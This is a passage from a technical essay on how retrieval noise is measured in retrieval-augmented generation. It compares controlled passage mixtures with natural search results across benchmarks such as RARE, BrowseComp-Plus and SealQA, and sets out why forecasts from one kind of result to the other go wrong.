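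True-or-false verdicts are also easy to overturn. A passage usually has to supply a plausible wrong answer to mislead a reader model on a trivia question, but a skeptical tone may be enough to change a verdict. In one RAGuard example, the claim was about 2010 and the post described the start of the Covid pandemic. The reader model treated the post as contradicting the claim and changed its correct verdict.

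The metrics also differ. RAGuard's headline result compares accuracy with and without posts, so it measures the net effect of gains and losses, while the no-degradation rate of Cao and colleagues counts only losses. With five posts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 5.9 points. If retrieval corrected 6 percent of its verdicts and made about 12 percent wrong, its no-degradation rate would be 88 percent. No reader had a net loss above 12.2 points with retrieved posts, so all eight could have had no-degradation rates above 80 percent while being less accurate with retrieval.

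### Questions that models cannot have memorized

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used company filings, OECD economic surveys and reports on US housing programs. GPT-4.1 extracted facts from more than 400 of these documents and linked them in a graph, and a pipeline turned connected facts into 48,322 questions. The pipeline can produce new questions from new filings, which reduces the chance that a reader model learned the answers in training.

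Their scoring rule is stricter than the no-degradation rate. A reader that answers correctly without passages must still answer correctly with them, whatever they contain. A reader that can't answer without passages must answer correctly if the passages contain the answer, and otherwise respond that it can't answer.

They scored nine readers on altered questions with the correct passage, on altered passages with the original question, and on the top three results from real retrievers. The alterations to passages included deleting the answer and translating the text into another language and back. These are the percentages of correct behavior for five of the readers:

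| Reader | Altered questions | Altered passages | Real search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 58.6 | 49.9 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.7 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.5 | 43.8 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 47.2 | 33.7 |

Zeng, Cao and colleagues conclude that readers consistently do worst on altered passages. That holds for seven of the nine readers, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1-8B did worst on real search results. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini scored within 4 points of each other on altered passages but 22 points apart on real results, so the difference would have been hard to predict from the artificial tests.

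The grading may be too lenient for the financial reports. An answer that doesn't match the reference text still counts as correct if an embedding model rates the two as more than 0.9 similar. An answer that differs from the reference only in a dollar amount might therefore pass, which could partly explain why readers scored best on these reports.

The experiment also used a single version of each collection. It shows how readers handle recent specialist documents, but not how the noise changes as a collection ages and contains both last year's figures and this year's.

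### The same corpus with different wording

The wording of the question changes the noise even when the corpus is fixed. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) altered questions in five ways and ran them through four retrievers. They used GPT-4o to make questions more formal, add unneeded detail or make them vaguer. They used a program to add typos to 10 or 25 percent of the words by replacing letters with their neighbors on the keyboard.

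The table gives recall at 5, the share of a question's gold passages that appear in the top five, in percent, for two of the retrievers:

| Version of the question | Natural Questions, BGE | Natural Questions, BM25 | BioASQ, BGE | BioASQ, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 35.9 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| More formal | 61.7 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
| Padded | 55.1 | 23.6 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| Vaguer | 51.6 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 33.4 |
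| Typos in 10% of words | 50.0 | 25.9 | 30.4 | 35.9 |
| Typos in 25% of words | 34.4 | 17.1 | 27.8 | 29.9 |

On Natural Questions, typos in a quarter of the words cut BGE's recall from 64.6 to 34.4 percent. If each question had exactly one gold passage, the average noise ratio in the top five would rise only from 0.87 to 0.93, but the share of lists with no gold passage would rise from 35 to 66 percent. The second change matters much more to the reader model.

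The wording of the questions can change which of two retrievers does better. On BioASQ's biomedical questions, BM25 beat BGE by 9 points with the original wording but trailed it by 8 with padded questions, because BM25 also searches for the words in the padding. Perçin and colleagues describe word-matching retrievers as more robust to typos, which is true in percentage points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On BioASQ, however, BM25 lost 15 points to the heavier typos and BGE lost 8.

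Given only correct passages, three readers of 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly handled the lighter typos. With real retrieval on Natural Questions, answer quality followed the retriever's recall. A controlled mixture with a misspelled question would therefore miss most of the damage from typos, because the experimenter has already chosen the passages.

Misspelling a quarter of the words in a question is probably severe compared with what users type. Google users typed the original Natural Questions, which already include some careless phrasing, and many search systems correct spelling before they search.

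### When the model writes the queries

A search agent writes its own queries, so the frequency of each possible input, *P(c)* in the first section, depends on the reader as well as on the retriever and the collection.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, measured how much. They took 830 questions that need persistent searching and built a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Human annotators verified the evidence for each question, and Google searches for parts of the questions supplied most of the rest. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. Here are four of the models, all from 2025 and all using the same dense retriever:

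| Model | Searches per question | Evidence documents found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | 36.9% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10.2 | 50.8% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5 | 21.7 | 79.0% | 70.1% |

With the same corpus, questions and retriever, GPT-5 found ten times as much of the evidence as Qwen3-32B. A single search with the full question found 14.5 percent of the evidence. The contrast was greater with BM25, where a single search found 1.2 percent and GPT-5's repeated searches found 61.7 percent. A conventional top-5 test with BM25 would have given the reader model almost nothing but noise and shown little about how GPT-5 performs with the same retriever.

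It is therefore hard to tell from an agent's score how well the agent resists noise. Claude Opus 4 found more evidence than GPT-4.1 but was hardly more accurate, perhaps because it used the evidence less well. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents and no noise, its accuracy rose by 58 points to 93.5 percent. That gain reflects both having all the evidence and not having to separate it from irrelevant documents.

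The share of noise also varies between agents. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the same BM25 search over 553 million documents. On 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, 38 percent of the distinct documents that GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved were relevant, compared with 11 percent for Gemma 4 31B and 9 percent for Qwen 3.5 9B. These figures probably exaggerate the noise, because documents that nobody had judged counted as irrelevant.

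### Fixed collections and live search

Benchmarks for search agents either fix the collection or use the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* uses a fixed collection because commercial search services change without notice and don't disclose how they rank pages. If an agent's score with live search rises by 5 points in six months, the search service may have improved rather than the agent. According to *CAFE* (2026), live search is closer to real browsing but limits controlled, repeatable evaluation.

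Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models with live search in *SealQA*. Their 254 questions are ones for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful results, and they kept revising the questions until several models failed. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 percent without search, 14.6 percent with Google results pasted into the prompt and 20.5 percent with ChatGPT's built-in search, so the same model could gain or lose from search depending on the search method.

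DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 22.4 to 11.0 percent with pasted search results. Another comparison in the paper shows a drop of only about 4 points, from 19.3 to 15.4 percent, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Search lowered the model's score by 20.8 points on questions whose answers had last changed before 2024, but raised it by 5.4 points on questions whose answers had changed in 2025, none of which it could answer from memory.

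Live tests of this kind are hard to repeat. The answers to a quarter of the questions usually change within a year, so Pham and colleagues set a review date for each answer. Scores from before and after an update are not quite comparable. They tested GPT-5 after releasing the questions, and it reached 63.8 percent with search, but they could not prevent it from finding the dataset online.

The fixed version, LongSeal, pairs each question with one helpful document and 12, 20 or 30 unhelpful ones. With the helpful document first, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 24.0 percent with 12 unhelpful documents, 6.3 percent with 20 and 3.9 percent with 30, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 32.7 to 29.5 percent. Anyone can rerun LongSeal exactly, but it is a controlled mixture and doesn't test the search system.

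| | Fixed collection | Live web search |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test a year later | Same documents | Different documents and rankings |
| Identifying the noise | Researchers can label documents in advance | Researchers have to inspect each run |
| Recent events | Missing after the collection date | Present, but the reference answers need updating |
| Leaks | Questions can end up in training data | The same, and an agent may find the answers online |

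Saving the results of a live search makes a single-query test repeatable. This does not work for testing an agent, because a new model will write queries whose results nobody has saved.

A fixed collection can also be unrepresentative. The one in *BrowseComp-Plus* was built around its questions, so the documents that don't help with one question were mostly gathered for another. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues avoided this by pairing questions from four benchmarks with ClimbMix, a collection that Nvidia assembled for training language models. But they kept only the 423 questions, some of them reworded, whose evidence they could verify there using BM25. Questions with evidence that BM25 cannot find were more likely to be dropped, which makes the noise look milder for any agent that uses BM25.

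The effect of retrieval noise is still hard to measure on questions that models can answer from memory. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 89.7 percent of the HotpotQA questions without searching and 94.6 percent with search. On the 80 *BrowseComp-Plus* questions, which are harder to answer from memory, the figures were 52.5 and 85.0 percent. Each model ran once, and one answer changes the *BrowseComp-Plus* score by 1.25 points.

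Different search systems can be used on the same document collection. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the *BrowseComp-Plus* documents with ordinary terminal tools and no index. These agents have no top-K list, so hit rate and precision at K do not apply to them.

### Naming the conditions

Defenders of natural tests can accept all this and reply that a natural test measures one combination of corpus, questions and retriever, and that researchers should name the combination and limit their claims to it. On this view, the results of Cao and colleagues apply only to their questions, their copy of Wikipedia and their two retrievers, and RAGuard's natural results apply only to political claims and Reddit posts.

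A report should describe its corpus in enough detail to identify it. The Wikipedia collection in *CORE* (2026), for example, contains 6,083,989 documents from the English snapshot of November 1, 2023, without redirects or pages under 200 characters and with articles cut at 200,000 characters. For an agent, a report should also give the number of results per search and how much of each document the agent can read. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4 to 43.6 percent when it could open whole documents instead of only their first 512 tokens.

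A result claimed only for the collection tested is less useful to anyone with a different collection. A company can test its own documents with its own users' questions, which requires reference answers but no passage labels. Researchers can repeat an experiment on several collections. Chen, Ma and colleagues did this by adding 9.7 million general web documents to their 100,195. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the dense retriever's accuracy lead over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They conclude that the smaller collection is adequate because the ranking of the retrievers stayed the same, but the smaller collection overstated the dense retriever's lead by a factor of about four.

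## Predicting one kind of result from the other

A team that knows how its own search behaves might hope to predict a reader's accuracy from published mixture scores, without running the reader. The obvious method is a weighted average. The team sorts its natural lists by composition, for example by whether they hold a relevant passage, and finds the share of questions with each composition. It then multiplies each share by the reader's published score on that kind of mixture and adds the results.

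This resembles the sum of *P(c)* × *A(c)* in the first section, but that sum gives a natural score exactly because its *A(c)* is the accuracy on only the questions for which the search produces input *c*. A mixture benchmark usually tests every question with every make-up, including questions whose evidence a real search would never find.

### When the weighted average is wrong

The error is easiest to see with two cases, evidence retrieved or not. For each question, let *S* be 1 if the search finds a relevant passage and 0 if it does not. Let *a*₁ be the reader's accuracy on the question with evidence in the input and *a*₀ its accuracy without. If *h* is the hit rate, then

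forecast = *h* × mean(*a*₁) + (1 − *h*) × mean(*a*₀).

In the real system, *a*₁ counts only where *S* is 1, and *a*₀ only where *S* is 0:

actual = mean(*S* × *a*₁ + (1 − *S*) × *a*₀) = mean(*a*₀) + mean(*S* × *b*),

where *b* = *a*₁ − *a*₀ is the benefit of having evidence. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. So

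actual = mean(*a*₀) + *h* × mean(*b*) + cov(*S*, *b*).

The first two terms are the forecast in a different order, which leaves

actual − forecast = cov(*S*, *b*).

The forecast is exact if evidence helps equally, on average, where the search succeeds and where it fails. Here is an invented example in which it does not:

| | Share of questions | Accuracy with evidence | Accuracy without | Benefit |
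|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search succeeds | 70% | 85 | 40 | 45 |
| Search fails | 30% | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| All questions | 100% | 80.5 | 31 | 49.5 |

A benchmark that tests every question both ways gives the scores in the bottom row, so the forecast is 0.7 × 80.5 + 0.3 × 31 = 65.65. The real system scores 85 on the questions where its search succeeds and 10 on the others, so its overall score is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 10 = 62.5, which is 3.15 below the forecast. The covariance gives the same gap. Because search success is a yes-or-no variable, its covariance with benefit equals *h*(1 − *h*) times the difference in average benefit between the two groups of questions, or 0.21 × (45 − 60) = −3.15.

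Harder failed questions make the forecast wrong only if the benefit of evidence also differs between the two rows. If the reader scored 55 on the failed questions with evidence instead of 70, they would be even harder, but the benefit would be 45 in both rows and the forecast would be exactly right. If it scored 40, the forecast would be 3.15 points too low. The error can't exceed a quarter of the difference in benefit, because *h*(1 − *h*) is never more than 0.25.

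The forecast is probably more often too high than too low. A famous fact appears on many pages, so the search finds it easily, but the reader often knows it already and gains little. Llama-3.3-70B answered 92.2 percent of one set of TriviaQA questions from memory, so evidence could add at most 7.8 points. Questions that take several steps have the opposite effect, since the search can miss their evidence and the reader can fail even when it has the evidence. Measuring the covariance requires a relevant passage for questions on which the search failed, and a natural test usually doesn't include one.

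Predicting a reader's response to noise from natural results has the same problem. In this example, evidence adds 45 points of accuracy on the questions where the search succeeded and would add 60 on those where it failed. In the natural results, accuracy is 85 percent on the first group and 10 percent on the second, and this 75-point gap could be mistaken for the effect of evidence. The gap is larger than either effect because the questions where the search succeeded are also easier.

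### Questions that the benchmark drops

Many mixture benchmarks drop the questions for which the search found nothing relevant, so they can't report the bottom row of that table. They measure only the 85 and the 40, and the forecast becomes 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 40 = 71.5. This is 0.3 × (40 − 10) = 9 points too high, because it assumes that the reader scores 40 without evidence on the dropped questions, as it does on the others, when it scores 10.

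This matters more when more questions are missing. Amiraz and colleagues dropped 3.7 percent of their Natural Questions set and 16.3 percent of their WebQuestions set. If the reader scored 30 points lower without evidence on those questions, as in the invented example, the forecasts would be too high by 1.1 and 4.9 points. RAG-Bench, which required two relevant passages per question, dropped about 42 percent, though many of those questions presumably had one relevant passage.

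This error is easy to fix. The researchers already have the lists the search returned for the dropped questions and know they contain nothing relevant. They only need to run the reader on those lists and report the score separately.

Preparing a collection can remove evidence before retrieval begins. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cut paragraphs into chunks and discarded the shortest ones, which removed the answers to 23 of the 500 test questions with 80-token chunks and 3 with 140-token chunks. No retriever could have found these answers, and the study counted the questions as failures. A benchmark built from passages known to contain the answer would not include such questions.

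### Passages with the wrong label

The forecast needs labels twice, to build the mixtures and to count how often each make-up occurs in natural lists. The commonest rule counts a passage as relevant if it contains the answer string. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, a study presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, checked this rule against human judgment. People labeled 115 questions, each with its context (all the text the reader receives), by whether the context was enough to answer the question. The rule had a precision of 87.0 percent and a recall of 75.8 percent, which correspond to these counts:

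| | People: enough to answer | People: not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer string | 47 | 7 |
| Does not contain it | 15 | 46 |

An experimenter who used the string rule to collect noise would take the 61 contexts in the bottom row, but about a quarter of them are enough to answer the question. A model trained to judge whether a text implies the answer was no better for collecting noise, since 17 of the 67 contexts it rejected were enough. It wrongly accepted only 3 contexts, compared with 7 for the string rule.

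These rates are probably worse than an experimenter would see with ordinary passages, because Joren and colleagues deliberately made the set hard, for example by adding text closely related to the question. They also counted a context as sufficient if it supported any plausible answer, even one that differs from the dataset's. Such a context can still mislead a reader, so it can sometimes belong among the noise.

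In the invented example, the same error rates would make a true hit rate of 70 percent look like 57 percent, which would lower the forecast from 65.65 to 59.2. The actual figure is 62.5, so the first error made the forecast about 3 points too high, and adding the second makes it about 3 points too low. Errors like these can offset each other, so a forecast may be close to the real score by luck.

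String matching can also produce false hits. The systems study gives "South", "5,000" and "VH1" as examples of answers that appear in many unrelated chunks. It therefore counted a hit only if a chunk came from the paragraph the question was written about. That rule avoids accidental matches, but it misses other paragraphs that state the same fact.

If a researcher sorts natural results into groups by label and then averages the groups' accuracies, weighted by group size, the average equals the original accuracy even if the labels are wrong. Labeling errors matter when scores measured on one set of passage lists are used to predict accuracy on another.

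### Evidence that is only partly there

A two-case forecast also assumes that evidence is either present or absent. Joren and colleagues instead ask whether the whole context supports a definite answer. In their example, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough, because there is a Paris in Texas, but the context is sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Google Research's summary of the work, the researchers call relevance alone "the wrong thing to measure".

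The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled the contexts in bulk. It agreed with the human labels 93 percent of the time and did not need the reference answer. It labeled 55.4 percent of the contexts in a sample of MuSiQue questions as insufficient. This is surprising, because the questions came from the dataset's "answerable" subset and each comes with a fixed set of 20 passages. The contexts were cut at 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. The model may have been too strict. The 115 human-labeled examples came from four other datasets, so its 93 percent accuracy may not hold for MuSiQue, where a question can require combining up to four facts.

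Leading models answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time when the context was insufficient. Memory alone explains only some of these correct answers, because others were on questions that the models got wrong without any context. Presumably a partial context can supply one of the facts needed while the model's memory supplies another, or it can narrow the options enough for a good guess.

Controlled mixtures, with or without a gold passage, don't measure accuracy on the insufficient contexts that natural retrieval returns. On a dataset where 55 percent of contexts are insufficient, each 10-point error in their assumed accuracy shifts the forecast of overall accuracy by 5.5 points.

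The forecast for wrong answers can be inaccurate even if the forecast for accuracy is correct. When the context was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often gave wrong answers or declined even when the context was sufficient. Two readers with the same accuracy can therefore give very different numbers of wrong answers.

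### Designs in between

Several designs keep part of a real search and control the rest:

| Design | Questions where the search fails | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| People label the retrieved passages | Kept | As retrieved |
| Gold passages plus the top non-gold results | Hidden, because the gold passages are always there | As retrieved |
| Noise added to a real list | Kept | Retrieved, plus the added noise |
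| Part of a real list replaced | Kept, and the experimenter creates more | Partly retrieved, partly substituted |

Thakur and colleagues introduced NoMIRACL, an early example of the first design, in 2023. It grew out of MIRACL, a dataset for testing search in 18 languages, in which native speakers judged the passages that a search returned for each question. Questions with no relevant passage are of little use in a search benchmark, since every retriever fails on them. NoMIRACL keeps these questions as one subset, where the reader should say that it doesn't know. The questions in its second subset each have at least one relevant passage.

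The labels are much better than string matching, and the noise comes from actual search results. But the two subsets contain different questions, so comparing a reader's behavior on them confuses the effect of evidence with the difficulty of the questions. The main scores also measure whether the reader declined to answer when it should have, not whether its answers were correct, so they can't be used directly to predict accuracy.

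Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, used the second design and also ran a natural test. In the first test, the reader received the gold passages and the retriever's top three non-gold ones, in shuffled order. In the second, it received the retriever's top five. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B without extra training:

| Input | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA |
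|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold plus three | 52.4 | 52.1 | 61.4 | 53.7 | 42.0 |
| Top five | 21.8 | 33.7 | 14.7 | 28.8 | 24.5 |

HotpotQA has the highest score in the controlled-mixture test and the lowest in the top-K retrieval test. The noise comes from the same retriever in both tests, so the most likely reason is that the search seldom found both of the paragraphs that most HotpotQA questions need. The controlled test supplies those paragraphs, so it doesn't measure whether the retriever can find them.

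It was better at predicting the value of a remedy. Liu, Lin and Liu changed how fine-tuning adjusts a model's attention, so that it could push down the weight of noise without disturbing the balance among relevant passages. They compared this with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the gain over LoRA in points, averaged over the five datasets:

| Reader | Gold plus three | Top five |
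|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.4 | +2.6 |

The readers scored about 30 points lower on the natural top-five lists, but a gain of roughly 2 points remained. In CUB, by contrast, gains on short artificial facts mostly vanished on more realistic passages. The gain may have remained here because the noise came from a real retriever's mistakes, although one small remedy is weak evidence for this. The first test did not predict which reader would gain most. Qwen gained least on that test and most on the natural lists, but differences of about a point could be chance.

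### Adding noise and replacing passages

Suppose a real list has ten passages and one of them is relevant. One experimenter replaces each passage with a random one 30 percent of the time. Another adds three random passages to the original ten. Both might call this 30 percent noise, and the average noise ratio is almost the same, 0.93 after replacement and 12/13 ≈ 0.92 after addition. But replacement removes the only relevant passage for 30 percent of questions, while addition never removes it.

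Replacement also removes evidence from easy and hard questions alike, while a real search does not. In the invented example, a search that always found the evidence, followed by 30 percent replacement, would give the forecast accuracy of 65.65. The real search, which failed on 30 percent of questions, gave 62.5.

The systems study, from June 2026, used replacement. It tested FLAN-T5-base, a small older model, on the 500 questions, and averaged four settings with two or five passages each:

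| Chance of replacing each passage | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.548 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.442 |

Simple proportion explains almost all of the fall in the hit rate. If every question had exactly one relevant chunk, the hit rate would shrink in proportion to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, from 0.711 to 0.632 and then 0.553. Between the first row and the last, F1 fell by 19 percent and the hit rate by 21 percent. So the reader seems to have lost points mainly because its evidence was missing, and there is little sign that the random chunks distracted it.

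The hit rate stopped predicting F1 when the number of passages changed. With no replacement, going from two passages to five raised the average hit rate from 0.726 to 0.834 but lowered F1 from 0.510 to 0.426. Distraction is one possible reason. Another is truncation, because the prompt put the question after the passages and the model's input was limited to 512 tokens. Inputs with five passages averaged 470 tokens, so some may have lost the question.

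Replacing retrieved text is a harsher test when the list is short. *ReFilter* retrieves three chunks by default, so replacing 33 percent of the text means replacing about one chunk, and 66 percent means two. If only one of the three is relevant, it disappears for a third of questions at 33 percent and for two-thirds at 66 percent. The 66 percent test then mostly measures how well a system performs without evidence.

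*RouteDRAG* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that answers questions about long documents with tables and figures, and decides for each question whether to call a search agent. At a noise ratio of 0.5, the test keeps everything the system retrieved and adds half as much again from unrelated documents. Added noise then makes up a third of the final list, whereas a noise ratio of 0.5 in RGB means that half of the documents are irrelevant.

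With noise, RouteDRAG's accuracy fell from 75.86 to 73.9 on the DocBench benchmark and from 53.80 to 52.3 on MMLongBench-Doc. At this noise level it led TAP-RAG, a rival system, by 5.9 and 13.5 points. But it had already led by 5.8 and 8.8 points without noise, so a lead under noise is not by itself evidence of robustness. The two systems lost about the same amount on DocBench. TAP-RAG lost clearly more only on MMLongBench-Doc, about 6 points compared with RouteDRAG's 1.5.

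They also inserted unrelated pages into the documents before indexing, up to half as many as each document originally had. RouteDRAG scored 74.5 and 51.3 in this test. Here the noise reaches the reader only if the search retrieves it, as in a real system with a cluttered collection.

In Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), *PAGE-RAG*, the noise goes in between the search and the reader. PAGE-RAG takes 20 retrieved candidates, links them in a graph through the names they share, and picks five pieces of text for the reader. Deng and colleagues added random documents from the same collection to the 20 candidates. The scores are F1:

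| Documents added | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.94 | 56.00 | 63.23 |
| 5 | 68.26 | 51.07 | 57.58 |
| 10 | 66.87 | 50.57 | 56.26 |
| 20 | 65.68 | 49.38 | 55.37 |

The reader can lose evidence even when the experiment only adds documents, because it always gets five pieces of text and any added one that PAGE-RAG picks replaces another. The added documents can also change the ranking of the original candidates, because PAGE-RAG gives more weight to links through names that are rare among the candidates, and a name becomes less rare when new documents mention it. On MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the first five added documents caused almost three-quarters of the total loss.

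RouteDRAG lost at most 2 points when Chen, Zhu and colleagues added noise to its results, and PAGE-RAG lost 5 to 8 points with 20 extra documents. This doesn't show that RouteDRAG is more robust, because the two tests used different datasets, readers and metrics and added noise at different stages.

### Forecasting from search quality alone

A developer could also judge a system by its search results alone. Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for longer answers, in a paper that shares the title *Beyond Relevance* with the one on distracting passages. They combined 15 search setups with four ways of writing a report from the results, and scored each report by its coverage, the share of expected facts that it stated and backed with a suitable citation.

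For the search results they used a metric called α-nDCG, which rewards a list for putting new facts near the top and gives less credit for repeating them. The table shows its correlation with coverage on 19 report topics, with news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian as the collection. The middle column compares individual topics, and the right-hand one compares the 15 setups by their averages:

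| How the system searches | By topic | By search setup |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Three queries | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Ten queries | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Repeated searches to fill gaps | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Samuel and colleagues call these correlations strong, but that description fits the first row better than the others. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31 percent of the variation between topics, and 0.26 for about 7 percent. With only 15 setups, the 95 percent interval is about 0.51 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.81, and −0.26 to 0.70 for 0.29. The setups also share components, so the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals.

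The correlation probably weakens because the metric scores the results for the original question, while the more elaborate systems generate their own queries. With repeated searches, BM25 plus a reranker reached a coverage of 0.559, compared with 0.532 for a dense retriever with the same reranker, even though the dense retriever had the better search score (0.691 against 0.583).

The search metric also mattered. When they scored the lists by how relevant each document was, rather than by how many different facts the list covered, the topic correlation fell to 0.14 with one query and to about zero for the other systems. On a second benchmark, with shorter questions, relevance did almost as well as α-nDCG.

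Across ten setups for writing articles from videos, better search was associated with slightly lower coverage (correlation −0.58). The events were well known, and Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model relied on what it had learned in training. Coverage ranged only from 86.6 to 90.9 percent, so there was little variation for search quality to explain.

Even a perfect correlation would only rank the search setups. It would not predict a particular reader's score with any of them, so it can't replace either kind of reader test.

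### What a study should report

It would be most useful for a study to also report the hit rate and the four accuracies from the invented example. These are the accuracies with and without evidence, measured separately for questions where the search succeeds and questions where it fails. Three of the four require only the dataset's questions and the search results. To measure the fourth, accuracy with evidence where the search fails, a researcher can replace the lowest-ranked passage from each failed search with a gold passage.

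Another team could then adapt the result to its own search. Suppose its search succeeds on every question where the first search did, plus another 10 percent of all questions, and that these extra questions are typical of those where the first search failed. The team would forecast a score of 0.7 × 85 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 68.5, a gain of 6 points over 62.5. Using only the overall averages, it would have forecast 70.6, up from 65.65. That score is too high and the gain is too small.

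A few more details would make other conversions possible:

- **The spread of relevant passages.** Average precision hides how unevenly relevant passages fall across questions, so a study should give the share of questions with zero, one, two or more.
- **Dropped questions.** Researchers should give their number and the reader's score on them with the lists that the search returned.
- **The labeling rule.** A hand check of even 100 "irrelevant" passages would show roughly how many contain the answer or part of it.
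- **How the noise went in.** This means whether it was added or substituted, at what stage, and what share of inputs lost all their evidence as a result.
- **Wrong answers and refusals.** A single accuracy figure combines them.
- **The prompt and the length limit.** In the experiments by Liu, Lin and Liu, moving the question from after the passages to before them raised the largest Llama model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 53.9 to 71.1 percent. If a mixture test and a natural test place the question differently, a forecast from one to the other could be off by more than most of the errors above.

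Publishing the result for every question would let a team whose users mostly ask about obscure products select the questions that resemble their users' questions and recompute the averages.
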